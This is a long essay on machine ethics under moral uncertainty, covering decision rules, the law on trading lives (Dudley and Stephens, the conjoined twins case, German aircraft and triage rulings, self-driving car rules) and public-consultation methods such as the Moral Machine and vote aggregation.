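The simplest way to avoid comparing values is to follow whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues show that the result can depend on how we count theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing, and could kill one person to save ten. Under this rule she should kill, because utilitarianism seems most likely to her. Then she learns that there are two slightly different kinds of utilitarianism and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both require the killing, but the theory that forbids it now has the highest credence, so under the same rule she should not kill.

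She can avoid this by choosing the *act* that is most likely to be right, whether one theory supports it or several. But she would then ignore how much is at stake. Susan would never split the drug, because she is certain that splitting it is not the best option.

Under this rule, wavering also changes the choice for more values of k. If a bystander's credence in View A moves between 0.4 and 0.7, it crosses one half, so his answer changes for every k above 5, where View B opposes turning. If he maximized expected value, his answer would change only for k between 7.7 and 14.3.

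### A parliament of moral views

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested in a 2009 post that we imagine, as a kind of metaphor, our moral views sending delegates to a parliament. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this into a method in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each view gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates can bargain and trade votes. They believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority a compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery picking something almost nobody supports.

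In their example, a woman called Kira is choosing between pork pie, pasta with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 percent to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to one that bans pork. The view she finds most likely favors the pie, which she would enjoy most. The pasta is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it.

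The bystander in Switch can only turn the trolley or leave it, so he has no compromise option. If the delegates in the moral parliament have nothing else to trade, the larger group wins. The parliament then gives the same answer as acting on the likelier view, and that answer is just as unstable.

The parliament does better when it can consider several questions together. A hospital might have to decide whether doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to give to another, and how much age should count when they allocate kidneys. Delegates who think taking the ventilator is killing could give way on kidneys in exchange for a ban on taking ventilators. A view's delegates can't gain influence over everything just by claiming that every decision is momentous, so the parliament is less open to fanaticism.

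Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament's preferences can also form a cycle. If three equally likely views rank three options in different orders, the parliament may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Someone who made such decisions one at a time could end up with a series of choices that every view ranks below some other series. Considering all of life's decisions at once would solve this, but nobody could do that. The bargaining rules also need to be specified, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) use bargaining theory to do this in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

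### Drawing lots

When two patients need one kidney and their claims are closely matched, a hospital could draw lots, as Taurek would. It could also weight the lottery by how many people favor each patient. In the pair that split people 53 to 47, patient A would then have a 53 percent chance and patient B 47 percent. A program that followed the majority would give the kidney to A every time the same choice came up.

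A weighted lottery also reduces the effect of wavering. If support for one option rises from 40 to 70 percent, its chance of being chosen rises by the same amount, whereas under majority rule it would go from always losing to always winning.

Expected choiceworthiness does not support lotteries unless one of the views values fairness for its own sake. Tossing a coin between an act worth 1.3 and one worth 0 is worth 0.65, less than choosing the first act. Lotteries are also a bad idea when one option might be monstrous. If the lottery is weighted by credence, someone with a 5 percent credence in a view that requires an atrocity would commit it one time in twenty.

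*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning program that weighs several moral considerations. The paper leaves out random choices, partly on the ground that randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. This seems too strict as a general rule. A patient who loses a fair draw has at least had the same chance as the other patient, and if their claims really are equal, it is hard to see what better reason the hospital could give him.

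### Waiting, and doing nothing

Susan might do better to learn more before she acts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that she could pay five dollars for a letter from her future self explaining what she will believe about chimpanzees after long reflection, and surely she should buy it.

We can calculate how much such a letter would be worth to the bystander. If k is 10 and p is 0.6, turning the trolley now has an expected value of 0.4. If he could first learn for certain which view is true, he would have a 60 percent chance of learning that he should turn it, for a gain of 4, and otherwise he would do nothing. That has an expected value of 2.4, which is 2 more than turning it now, so he should be willing to wait if waiting would lose fewer than two lives. Waiting can't be worth more than this, and it will usually be worth less because reflection rarely produces certainty.

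Because we may learn more later, it also makes sense to prefer options we can undo. A hospital might put a patient on a ventilator for a trial period and then review the decision. But anyone who thinks removing the ventilator is killing will deny that the hospital can undo its decision. Refusing the ventilator isn't reversible either if the patient dies.

Waiting and doing nothing also harm people. The trolley reaches the five while the bystander thinks, and a donor kidney deteriorates while a committee discusses who should get it. A rule of doing nothing when in doubt amounts to a strong moral view, though it may look neutral. In the Switch example, a bystander who refuses to turn the trolley unless he is 95 percent sure of View A acts as though killing were 81 times as bad as letting die.

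### Referring the case to a person

A program can also leave the choice to a person. Slashdot's *Giving Algorithms a Sense of Uncertainty Could Make Them More Ethical*, a discussion of a 2019 article in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes a proposal for an algorithm that finds several solutions and shows people the trade-offs of each. One reader objected that the human then makes the ethical choice, not the algorithm. That is true, but it counts against the proposal only if the human would choose worse than the algorithm.

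A doctor might not choose more consistently than the program, since people in the kidney study sometimes changed their answers on the disputed pairs. Similar patients might then get different decisions on different days. But a doctor can examine the patients, ask for information the program lacks, consult a colleague and explain her decision to the patient she didn't choose.

The designers still need a rule for which cases to refer to a person. They could have the program refer a case when its answer changes within the range over which people's credences waver. With credences between 0.4 and 0.7, the program would refer Switch if k were 10, but decide it itself if k were 6 or 20. This would reserve people's time for close calls, but it only works where there is time to ask. A car about to hit someone has no time, so it has to follow whatever rule its designers chose.

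### Building uncertainty into machines

Some researchers want machines to use such methods themselves. In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017), Bogosian argues that designers should make machines that are fundamentally uncertain about morality, because moral philosophers disagree so widely, and he describes a computational framework for doing so. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim discuss the problem for self-driving cars in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017).

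A machine of this kind needs a source for its credences. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) proposes a statistical model that sorts people into a few classes with distinct moral preferences and uses these classes to represent moral uncertainty. This gives designers figures to work with, but the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. If the survey included Footbridge and Switch, the sizes of the classes might also depend on which case people saw first.

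The more recent *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* describes a program that evaluates whole plans instead of single acts. The program judges every step separately by each moral consideration, using expected value for a utilitarian one, for example. The approach suits machines that act continuously, though the designers still have to decide which considerations to include.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) concerns how to make a system's moral credences reflect context. Designers who let credences change with the situation must decide which features of the situation should be allowed to affect them. Whether a pedestrian has the right of way may be a good reason for a car to give one moral view more weight than another, but the case the car handled a minute earlier is not.

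## What does the law say about trading lives, and can a machine follow it?

A designer who does not want to decide when a machine may kill one person to save others could program it to follow the law. Judges have ruled on real cases of this kind but have reached different conclusions, often for the same reasons that divide philosophers. Several governments have also begun to write rules for self-driving cars.

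### Killing to survive at sea

In July 1884, three English sailors and a seventeen-year-old boy, Richard Parker, were adrift in an open boat after losing their yacht in a storm. According to a summary for law students, *R v Dudley and Stephens (1884) 14 QBD 273*, they had gone seven days without food and five without water. Two of the men, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, wanted to draw straws to decide who should die, but the third man refused. The two killed the boy instead, because he was close to death and had no family. All three men ate his body, and rescuers found them four days later.

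In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the cabin boy. The jurors said they did not know whether this made the killing murder and left the question to the judges. The Queen's Bench Division decided unanimously that it was murder.

Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, reviewed the older English legal writers and concluded that when they allowed a private person to kill from necessity, nearly all of them meant self-defense. Lord Hale, for example, thought that a man threatened with death unless he killed an innocent bystander should die rather than do it. Francis Bacon, however, wrote that a drowning man may push someone else off a plank to save himself. Coleridge replied that Bacon cited no authority, and that if he meant that people may generally save themselves by killing an innocent neighbor, this was no longer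 the law.

Coleridge also worried about who would decide. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" he asked. In the boat, the men who stood to benefit from the killing had decided it was necessary, and they had chosen the youngest and weakest person. He saw no acceptable way to compare the value of their lives, whether by strength, intellect or anything else.

He accepted that the men had suffered terribly and that judges must sometimes "set up standards we cannot reach ourselves". If the law was too harsh on them, the Crown could show mercy. It did, and they served six months in prison instead of hanging.

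### Separating conjoined twins

In *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2000), the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate twin girls, Jodie and Mary, who were joined at the pelvis, although the operation would certainly kill Mary. Each girl had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary lived only because a shared artery brought her oxygenated blood from Jodie. Without surgery both would die, probably within six months, but separation could save Jodie. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused consent.

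All three judges allowed the operation, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Ward weighed the twins' interests against each other and looked for the less harmful outcome. He also compared the operation to self-defense, since Mary was killing Jodie, though through no fault of her own. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. According to PastPaperHero's summary, *Re A (Conjoined Twins)*, this defense requires that the act avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and do harm in proportion to the harm it avoids. Brooke thought he was avoiding the sailors' mistake because Mary's own condition, not anyone's choice, determined which twin could not survive.

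Lord Justice Robert Walker's argument is close to the doctrine of double effect. He said the surgeons would foresee Mary's death, but it would not be their "purpose or intention" (*Re A (conjoined twins) [2001] 2 WLR 480*). He even thought the operation was in the best interests of both girls.

The operation went ahead and Jodie survived. In *Separating conjoined twins*, a note on clinical law, Wheeler (2019) doubts that surgeons could rely on the decision today. He thinks they might have to persuade a jury that they had not committed murder, or that they had a defense.

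### The lesser evil

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, includes a more general rule, the "choice of evils" defense. It applies when someone breaks the law because he believes this is necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law is meant to prevent, unless the legislature has ruled the defense out. The defense does not exclude killing. Lyons (2013) presents this as a challenge to the traditional ban on taking innocent lives.

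Hawaii enacted a version in 1972 that also requires the harm to be imminent. According to the commentary published with the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, every life has equal value, so saving more lives than one takes can justify a killing. Its example is a crew who threw passengers out of an overloaded boat that would otherwise have sunk with a much greater loss of life. The commentary also includes a practical argument that the threat of punishment would not deter such killings, because people will probably kill a few to save many whatever the law says. By this reasoning, Dudley and Stephens might have gone free, since one person died and three lived.

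Few American legislatures have gone as far as Hawaii's. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that the federal government and most states have never enacted a general necessity defense, and that the states that have one restrict it heavily. Missouri's statute, for example, excludes murder, and Kentucky's allows no justification for "an intentional homicide" (Cohan, *Homicide by Necessity*, 2006).

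### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

A German law once allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft, as a last resort, if the people in control of it meant to use it to kill others. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck this down because the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule and because the rule violated the passengers' right to life and their human dignity. The court said they would be "killed as a means to save others" and that the state would be treating them as objects.

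The judges called it a preposterous fiction that people who board a plane consent to being shot down. They did not think it mattered that the passengers would soon die anyway, because the constitution protects every life equally, however long it will last. The state must also protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means. Associations of pilots and cabin crew had told the court that officials on the ground could rarely be sure what was happening on board, so those officials might order a plane shot down on mere suspicion. The court did allow the state to shoot down an aircraft carrying only attackers, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back.

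The phrase "as a means" is surprising here, because the passengers' deaths are a side effect by the usual test for double effect. Shooting down the plane would protect the people on the ground just as well if every passenger had parachuted to safety. The court seems to object more broadly that the state may not choose to sacrifice some innocent people to save others.

### Could the bystander in Switch go to prison?

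In England, the bystander would have a better defense than Dudley and Stephens. He gains nothing by turning the trolley, so Coleridge's worry about people judging in their own favor does not apply. The three conditions of necessity also seem to be met, because the five will certainly die otherwise, only the switch can save them, and one death is less bad than five. But Mary was going to die within months and her dependence on Jodie was the source of the danger, whereas the man on the side track might live for decades and threatens nobody. The bystander would therefore have an arguable defense, but it might not succeed.

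In Hawaii, the official commentary supports turning the trolley. It also seems to support the surgeon in Transplant, who would kill a young man for his organs to save five people. A court could avoid this result because the commentary allows a jury to convict someone who "exceeded the reasonable bounds of intelligence and morality". The jurors would then have to decide whether the killing was immoral, so a designer could not avoid moral judgments by relying on the law. In Kentucky, the bystander would have no such defense unless he could show that a death he foresaw but did not aim at was unintentional.

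The German ruling was about what parliament may authorize, and the court left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot down the plane anyway. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of experts appointed by the transport minister, says that an ordinary driver who kills someone in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which spares a person from blame for an unlawful act. The bystander in Germany would probably have at most an excuse.

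These authorities disagree most directly about people who are going to die soon anyway. Mary's short life expectancy was important to the English decision, whereas the German court held that it made no difference how long the passengers had left to live. A program that had to apply both rulings would need to consider a victim's life expectancy in England and ignore it in Germany.

### Germany's rules for self-driving cars

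A former judge of the Constitutional Court chaired the Ethics Commission, which included engineers, lawyers, philosophers, car industry executives and a Catholic bishop. It published twenty rules. Under rule 5, the first aim is to design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. If a car cannot avoid doing harm, rule 7 requires it to damage property or injure animals rather than people. Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission thought these choices depend too much on the situation to be standardized or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".

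Rule 9 forbids a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It continues, "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another," but then adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These two provisions seem to conflict. If a car is heading for five people and could swerve into one, a program that reduces the number of injuries would swerve, but that appears to offset the one against the five.

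The commission's explanation depends on the programmer deciding before the accident, without knowing who will be in it. At that point, a program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest, even the people it eventually kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but reduces the risk of infection for everyone.

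This argument works only if people do not know which position they are likely to be in. Suppose a car will kill five people unless it swerves and kills one. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the car drives on and a 1 in 6 chance if it swerves, so she should want it to swerve. But if her chance of being the one is *r*, her chance of dying is 1 − *r* if the car drives on and *r* if it swerves, so swerving benefits her only when *r* is less than one half. A man who nearly always walks alone would be safer if cars never swerved towards the smaller group. The condition also fails in ordinary driving whenever a car reduces a cyclist's risk by increasing an oncoming driver's.

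The commission also had to explain why its rule was consistent with the aircraft ruling. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview about the commission's work, answers that the hijacked plane contains real people whom we can identify, while a car's programming is general. But parliament passed the aircraft law before anyone knew who would be on the plane, and the person a car swerves into is as real as any passenger. A better distinction is that under the aircraft law an official would have had to order the deaths of particular people, whereas nobody makes a further decision once a car is on the road. Still, it is hard to see why this should make the killing more acceptable, since the programmers could foresee it.

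Despite its own argument, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed any killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong. It then suggested that when several lives are already in immediate danger, it seems reasonable to require the course that kills the fewest people. That might apply to a car sliding towards two groups at once, but not to Switch, where the man on the side track is safe until someone turns the trolley. The members could not agree on such cases and recommended further study.

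### From guidelines to law

Germany made part of this binding in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles. Their accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority, and if they cannot avoid endangering one life or another, they may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The act does not include the commission's ban on offsetting victims, so it leaves open whether a car may consider how many people are at risk.

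A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles forbids them from weighing people by personal characteristics or putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, focuses on avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions rather than on choosing between victims.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) explains that officials will now analyze responses to the draft, and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. The government expects the full framework to be ready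 by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, none of which mentions dilemmas. Under these principles, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They should seek to minimize the risk to their occupants and other road users while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". When a safety risk occurs, they should seek to minimize the potential for harm.

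These aims can conflict when a car reduces the total risk by moving away from a cyclist and towards an oncoming driver. The draft principle gives no figure for how much extra risk to drivers would be "disproportionate". techUK, which represents technology companies, welcomed the decision to describe behavior instead of setting numerical targets. That may be sensible for regulators, who can judge a car's record as a whole, but engineers still have to choose a number for the car to use.

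The comparison with a careful human driver does not settle the matter either. We cannot say whether a careful driver would swerve into one person to save five without knowing whether the law allows it, and English law is unclear about that.

A machine can fairly easily obey a ban on using someone's age or gender, because designers can leave that information out of the calculation. But under the draft British principles, vehicles should also be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, so a car needs to detect that a pedestrian is a child. A designer who wanted to satisfy the German rule as well could have the car slow down more for a child but ignore her age once a crash was unavoidable. The program would then need to define when a crash becomes unavoidable, and the child's protection could depend on that definition.

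### A triage rule that disappeared

Germany also had a law on how hospitals choose which patients get ventilators. During the Covid pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to the Constitutional Court that they might be at a disadvantage if intensive care ran short, and in 2021 the court ruled that the legislature had to protect them. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act.

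The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports that when an infectious disease contributed to a shortage, German law required doctors to choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. They could not consider disability, age or frailty. In general, two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also forbade doctors to take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

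Section 5c would therefore have settled whether a doctor may move a ventilator to a patient with a better chance. A program could have followed much of it, if the program's survival estimates did not indirectly penalize disabled patients. But doctors complained that the rule interfered with their freedom to practice their profession, and the Constitutional Court declared it void in an order published on November 4, 2025.

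The court held, with two of its eight judges dissenting, that the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, which was a matter for the individual states. It did not decide whether the rule was fair to patients or whether moving a ventilator is wrong. The decision applies retroactively, so section 5c now counts as never having been in force. The duty to protect disabled people remains, and the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organizations, has said that action is urgently needed.

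### Why designers might defer to the law

Coleridge's question about who should judge also points to the best argument for following the law. A car company that decides whom to protect is choosing for pedestrians who never agreed to let it. It also has a financial interest in favoring its passengers, who are its customers. A legislature at least represents both groups, and voters can remove it.

Public rules also make machines more predictable. If every car follows the same rule, a cyclist does not need to know who made the car behind her. Two hospitals using the same triage law should treat similar patients alike, even if their doctors would have disagreed. It would also matter less that designers' judgments can change when they consider Footbridge before Switch, because the statute would stay the same.

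The law can also identify someone to hold responsible. The Ethics Commission expected responsibility to move from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules. It compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. When an airbag inflates incorrectly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every precaution that could reasonably be expected. A company that knows this standard in advance can work to meet it, and a victim's family knows whom to sue.

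These are good reasons to follow a clear and reasonably just law even when one disagrees with some of its results. A designer who ignored such a law because she had a different intuition about Switch would need to explain why her intuition should govern other people's lives.

### Judging an act and writing a program

The law is least clear in the cases where designers most need guidance. England has one famous decision against killing from necessity and another allowing it, though surgeons may be unable to rely on the second. American states disagree. The German rules forbid weighing people by age but leave partly open whether their number may count. A car's program might have to change when the car crossed a border, which would be hard to justify to someone who thinks the moral question has the same answer on both sides.

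Courts usually judge an act after it has happened, when they can hear from witnesses and consider what the person knew and felt. A programmer has to decide beforehand for a whole class of cases. The German commission makes this point in Rule 8, warning that people cannot easily turn such judgments into general instructions.

The law can forbid everyone to kill and still leave room for leniency towards someone who did so under terrible pressure. Coleridge could keep a strict rule because the Crown could be merciful to the men who broke it, and the German court could forbid parliament to authorize a killing while leaving open what should happen to a pilot who fired. A designer can program a car to follow the rule, but she cannot rely on that leniency in the same way. If she writes a program that will kill one person to save five, she does so months in advance, with time to take advice, so she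 can't claim that she panicked.

A designer could respond by programming the machine to always follow the strict rule. The machine would then let people die in cases where we might excuse, or even admire, a human who broke the law to save them. It would do so even if a million lives were at stake, unless someone had written an exception and decided when it applied.

Lawful conduct can also be unjust. English law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, so a bystander who could save five people by pressing a button, without harming anyone, may usually walk away. Before the German court's 2021 decision, a triage program might have disadvantaged disabled patients without breaking any rule specific to triage. The complainants needed moral and constitutional arguments to show that the law should change.

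### Does the law settle the moral question?

In the German triage case, the judges settled only who had the power to make the rule. A state parliament could now pass the same rule, or perhaps one that allowed doctors to move ventilators between patients, as long as it protected disabled people. The judges gave no reason to think either rule would be morally better.

When judges address the moral question, they use arguments that philosophers also use. Robert Walker distinguished between what surgeons intend and what they foresee, Hawaii's commentary compared the number of lives at stake, and the German court refused to let the state treat people as means. These sources are useful evidence of what thoughtful people conclude when a decision has real consequences and they must publish their reasons. But a judge's reliance on something similar to the doctrine of double effect gives someone who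 doubts the doctrine no reason to accept it.

A law can still change what a designer ought to do. If there is no fact about exactly how much risk a car may impose on its driver to protect a cyclist, a legislature can set a reasonable limit, and everyone then has a moral reason to follow it. If there is a right answer but nobody can identify it with confidence, a fair public procedure may still be better than leaving each company to guess.

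A hospital that applied section 5c in 2023 could have told a dying patient's family that parliament had forbidden doctors to take a ventilator from another patient. That would have explained why the doctors did not follow their own judgment, though the family could still have asked whether parliament was right.

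## Can public consultation settle the hard cases?

Most legislatures have said little about whom a machine should protect when it cannot protect everyone. Some researchers have therefore asked the public, and others have worked out how a car could follow the answers.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked what the car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

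In each dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members, drawn from a cast of twenty that included a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. A session had thirteen dilemmas, one of them completely random. The program drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, the number of lives, and humans against pets. The program also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

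Because so many features varied, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the choice was between young and old, users saved the young about three times out of four, 49 percentage points more often than they saved the old. They had only weak preferences for staying on course and for saving pedestrians over passengers. Among the individual characters, users were most inclined to save the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they saved the criminal less often than the dog.

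The researchers grouped 130 countries by their pattern of preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. People in countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more, and people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

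Across the whole sample, dividing people by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference. Both men and women favored saving women, for example, though women did so more strongly. The clusters also differ mainly in how strong their preferences are. These differences still matter to a programmer. If a car must choose between two children and three old people, whom it saves depends on the relative strength of the preferences for saving the young and for saving more people.

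### Who answered, and what could they say?

The visitors were self-selected, and most of those who gave demographic details were men, had gone to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what society wants. When they reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, gender, income and education, only one preference changed direction or rank, the weak one between passengers and pedestrians. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who visit such a website and people who don't.

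A more serious criticism is that visitors had to choose which group would die, so they could not say that the car should ignore whether someone was a man or a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain for general rules instead. Among those who had to choose between killing men to save women and the reverse, 87.7 percent chose to save women. Others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9 percent of them did. Most of them also chose equal treatment for age, fitness and social status.

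The third option did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In another study, Bigman and Gray therefore changed it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but 53.1 percent now wanted the car to favor people who were obeying the law.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this change of wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They added that one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people "indiscriminately", which sounds much worse.

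They also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their thirteen dilemmas, visitors could move sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The 585,531 people who used the sliders still tended to favor humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equality, in line with the weak preferences in the dilemmas. The slider and dilemma results clearly conflicted only on social status, where people had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but put the slider in the middle.

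The sliders address part of the criticism, but each one started at a preference estimated from the user's answers to the dilemmas, which may have kept people close to those answers. The disagreement about age remains. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while Moral Machine users favored the young whether they judged cases or moved sliders. Someone writing a rule for cars would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the public supports the German ban on distinguishing people by age, depending on which survey they used.

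Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may measure the same stable preferences in different ways, or may reveal different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and not yet settled. The second possibility fits the evidence that people sometimes construct a moral judgment to suit the task. In that case, neither survey shows what the public thinks about age, because many people have not yet decided.

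### Turning answers into votes

A car must act even when nobody has voted on the exact case it faces. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that predicts how people would vote, built using about 18 million Moral Machine choices from 1.3 million people.

The system first fits a model to each person's choices, much like the one in the kidney study. The model weights 23 features, such as how many girls or elderly men an outcome would affect and whether they were crossing legally, and uses the weights to score each outcome. The system then averages everyone's weights into a single model of society. In an emergency, the car would use this model to choose the available outcome with the highest score. The researchers meant the system only for dilemmas that the car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle.

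Averaging the individual models in advance saves time, since a car can't run a million models in a split second. It also loses little accuracy. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, the average model picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time. But this only compares models with other models, so it doesn't show that the models' choices match those of the real people, which the researchers couldn't check with these data.

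There is reason to doubt that they would, because each person had made only about 14 choices. When the researchers simulated voters whose weights they knew, they found the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. Better data can help. In a related project, people involved with a food charity in Pittsburgh chose which organizations should receive donations, and many answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy.

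This kind of model assumes that each extra unit of a feature matters as much as the last, and asking more questions would not fix that. Half of the twenty people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys used thresholds or other rules that don't work this way. Someone might, for example, ignore a difference in waiting time unless it was more than two years. A single weight for waiting time can't represent that view, even if it is averaged over a million people.

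### What averaging does to a minority

Even if every model were perfect, the average might treat some people unfairly. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how often a minority would get its way when it disagreed with the majority, using a simplified population in which everyone within each group has the same values.

We can picture each group's weights as an arrow of the same length. The closer two arrows point, the more often the groups agree. The average arrow lies between them, nearer to the majority's, and the minority's share of the disputes is:

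minority's share = angle between the majority's arrow and the average ÷ angle between the two groups' arrows

For a minority of 30 percent, this formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | How often the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 percent share, and it wins even less as the groups move further apart. The people who most need protection from the majority's values therefore get the least influence. Averaging still gives this minority more than a separate majority vote on each case would, since the other 70 percent would win every vote.

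The results are worse if people answer strategically. A majority that expects the minority to pull the average one way can exaggerate its own values in the opposite direction. Feffer and colleagues show that this can cancel the minority's influence completely. The minority can respond by changing its own answers, and sometimes the two sides keep adjusting indefinitely. But whenever they reach a point where neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute.

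Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, because no car would act on their answers. If survey results determined how cars behaved, cycling groups and taxi firms would have a reason to organize people to answer in their favor. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the voting method to other ways of ranking the options, leaves the problem of manipulation for later research.

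The system could prevent this by choosing one person at random for each case and following that person's model. Nobody could then gain by lying, and a 30 percent minority would win 30 percent of disputes. Economists call this method random dictatorship, and Feffer and colleagues note that it has serious drawbacks. Like any lottery weighted by support, it would sometimes pick a monstrous option.

### Do large numbers make the answer reliable?

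Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some visitors answered carelessly or inconsistently, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out. They also quote a stronger claim by Vincent Conitzer and others, that the moral mistakes of individuals may be "washed out in the aggregate". The best argument for this is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and that *n* people, an odd number, judge it independently. If each has a probability *p* of being right, then:

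chance that the majority is right = the sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the *k* people who are right. As the group grows, the majority becomes more reliable if *p* is above one half and less reliable if *p* is below one half.

The theorem also requires people's judgments to be independent. Suppose a survey picks one of two equally likely descriptions of a case and gives it to everyone. Under one description, each person has a 75 percent chance of being right, and under the other only 45 percent. Each person is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but people tend to be wrong together.

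| | One person | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Each right 45% of the time, independently | 45% | 16% | Less than 1% |
| Each right 75% or 45% of the time, depending on a shared description | 60% | 58% | 50% |

In the last row, a crowd does worse than one person, and a larger crowd does worse still. When the description is bad, a large crowd is almost certain to get the answer wrong.

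Framing can bias a survey in a way that more respondents would not correct. In the experiment about a deadly disease, most academics chose one program under one wording and a different program under the other. Asking a million more of them would only have made each majority clearer.

Surveyors can reduce this problem by giving each person one of the two descriptions at random. People's mistakes are then no longer shared, and a majority of 101 people is again right about 98 percent of the time. The Moral Machine put its dilemmas in random order, and Awad and colleagues found that neither the order nor an outcome's position on the screen affected the results much. But randomizing helps only when surveyors can vary the cause of the bias. Every visitor to the Moral Machine had to choose a victim, so randomizing could not remove the effect of that format.

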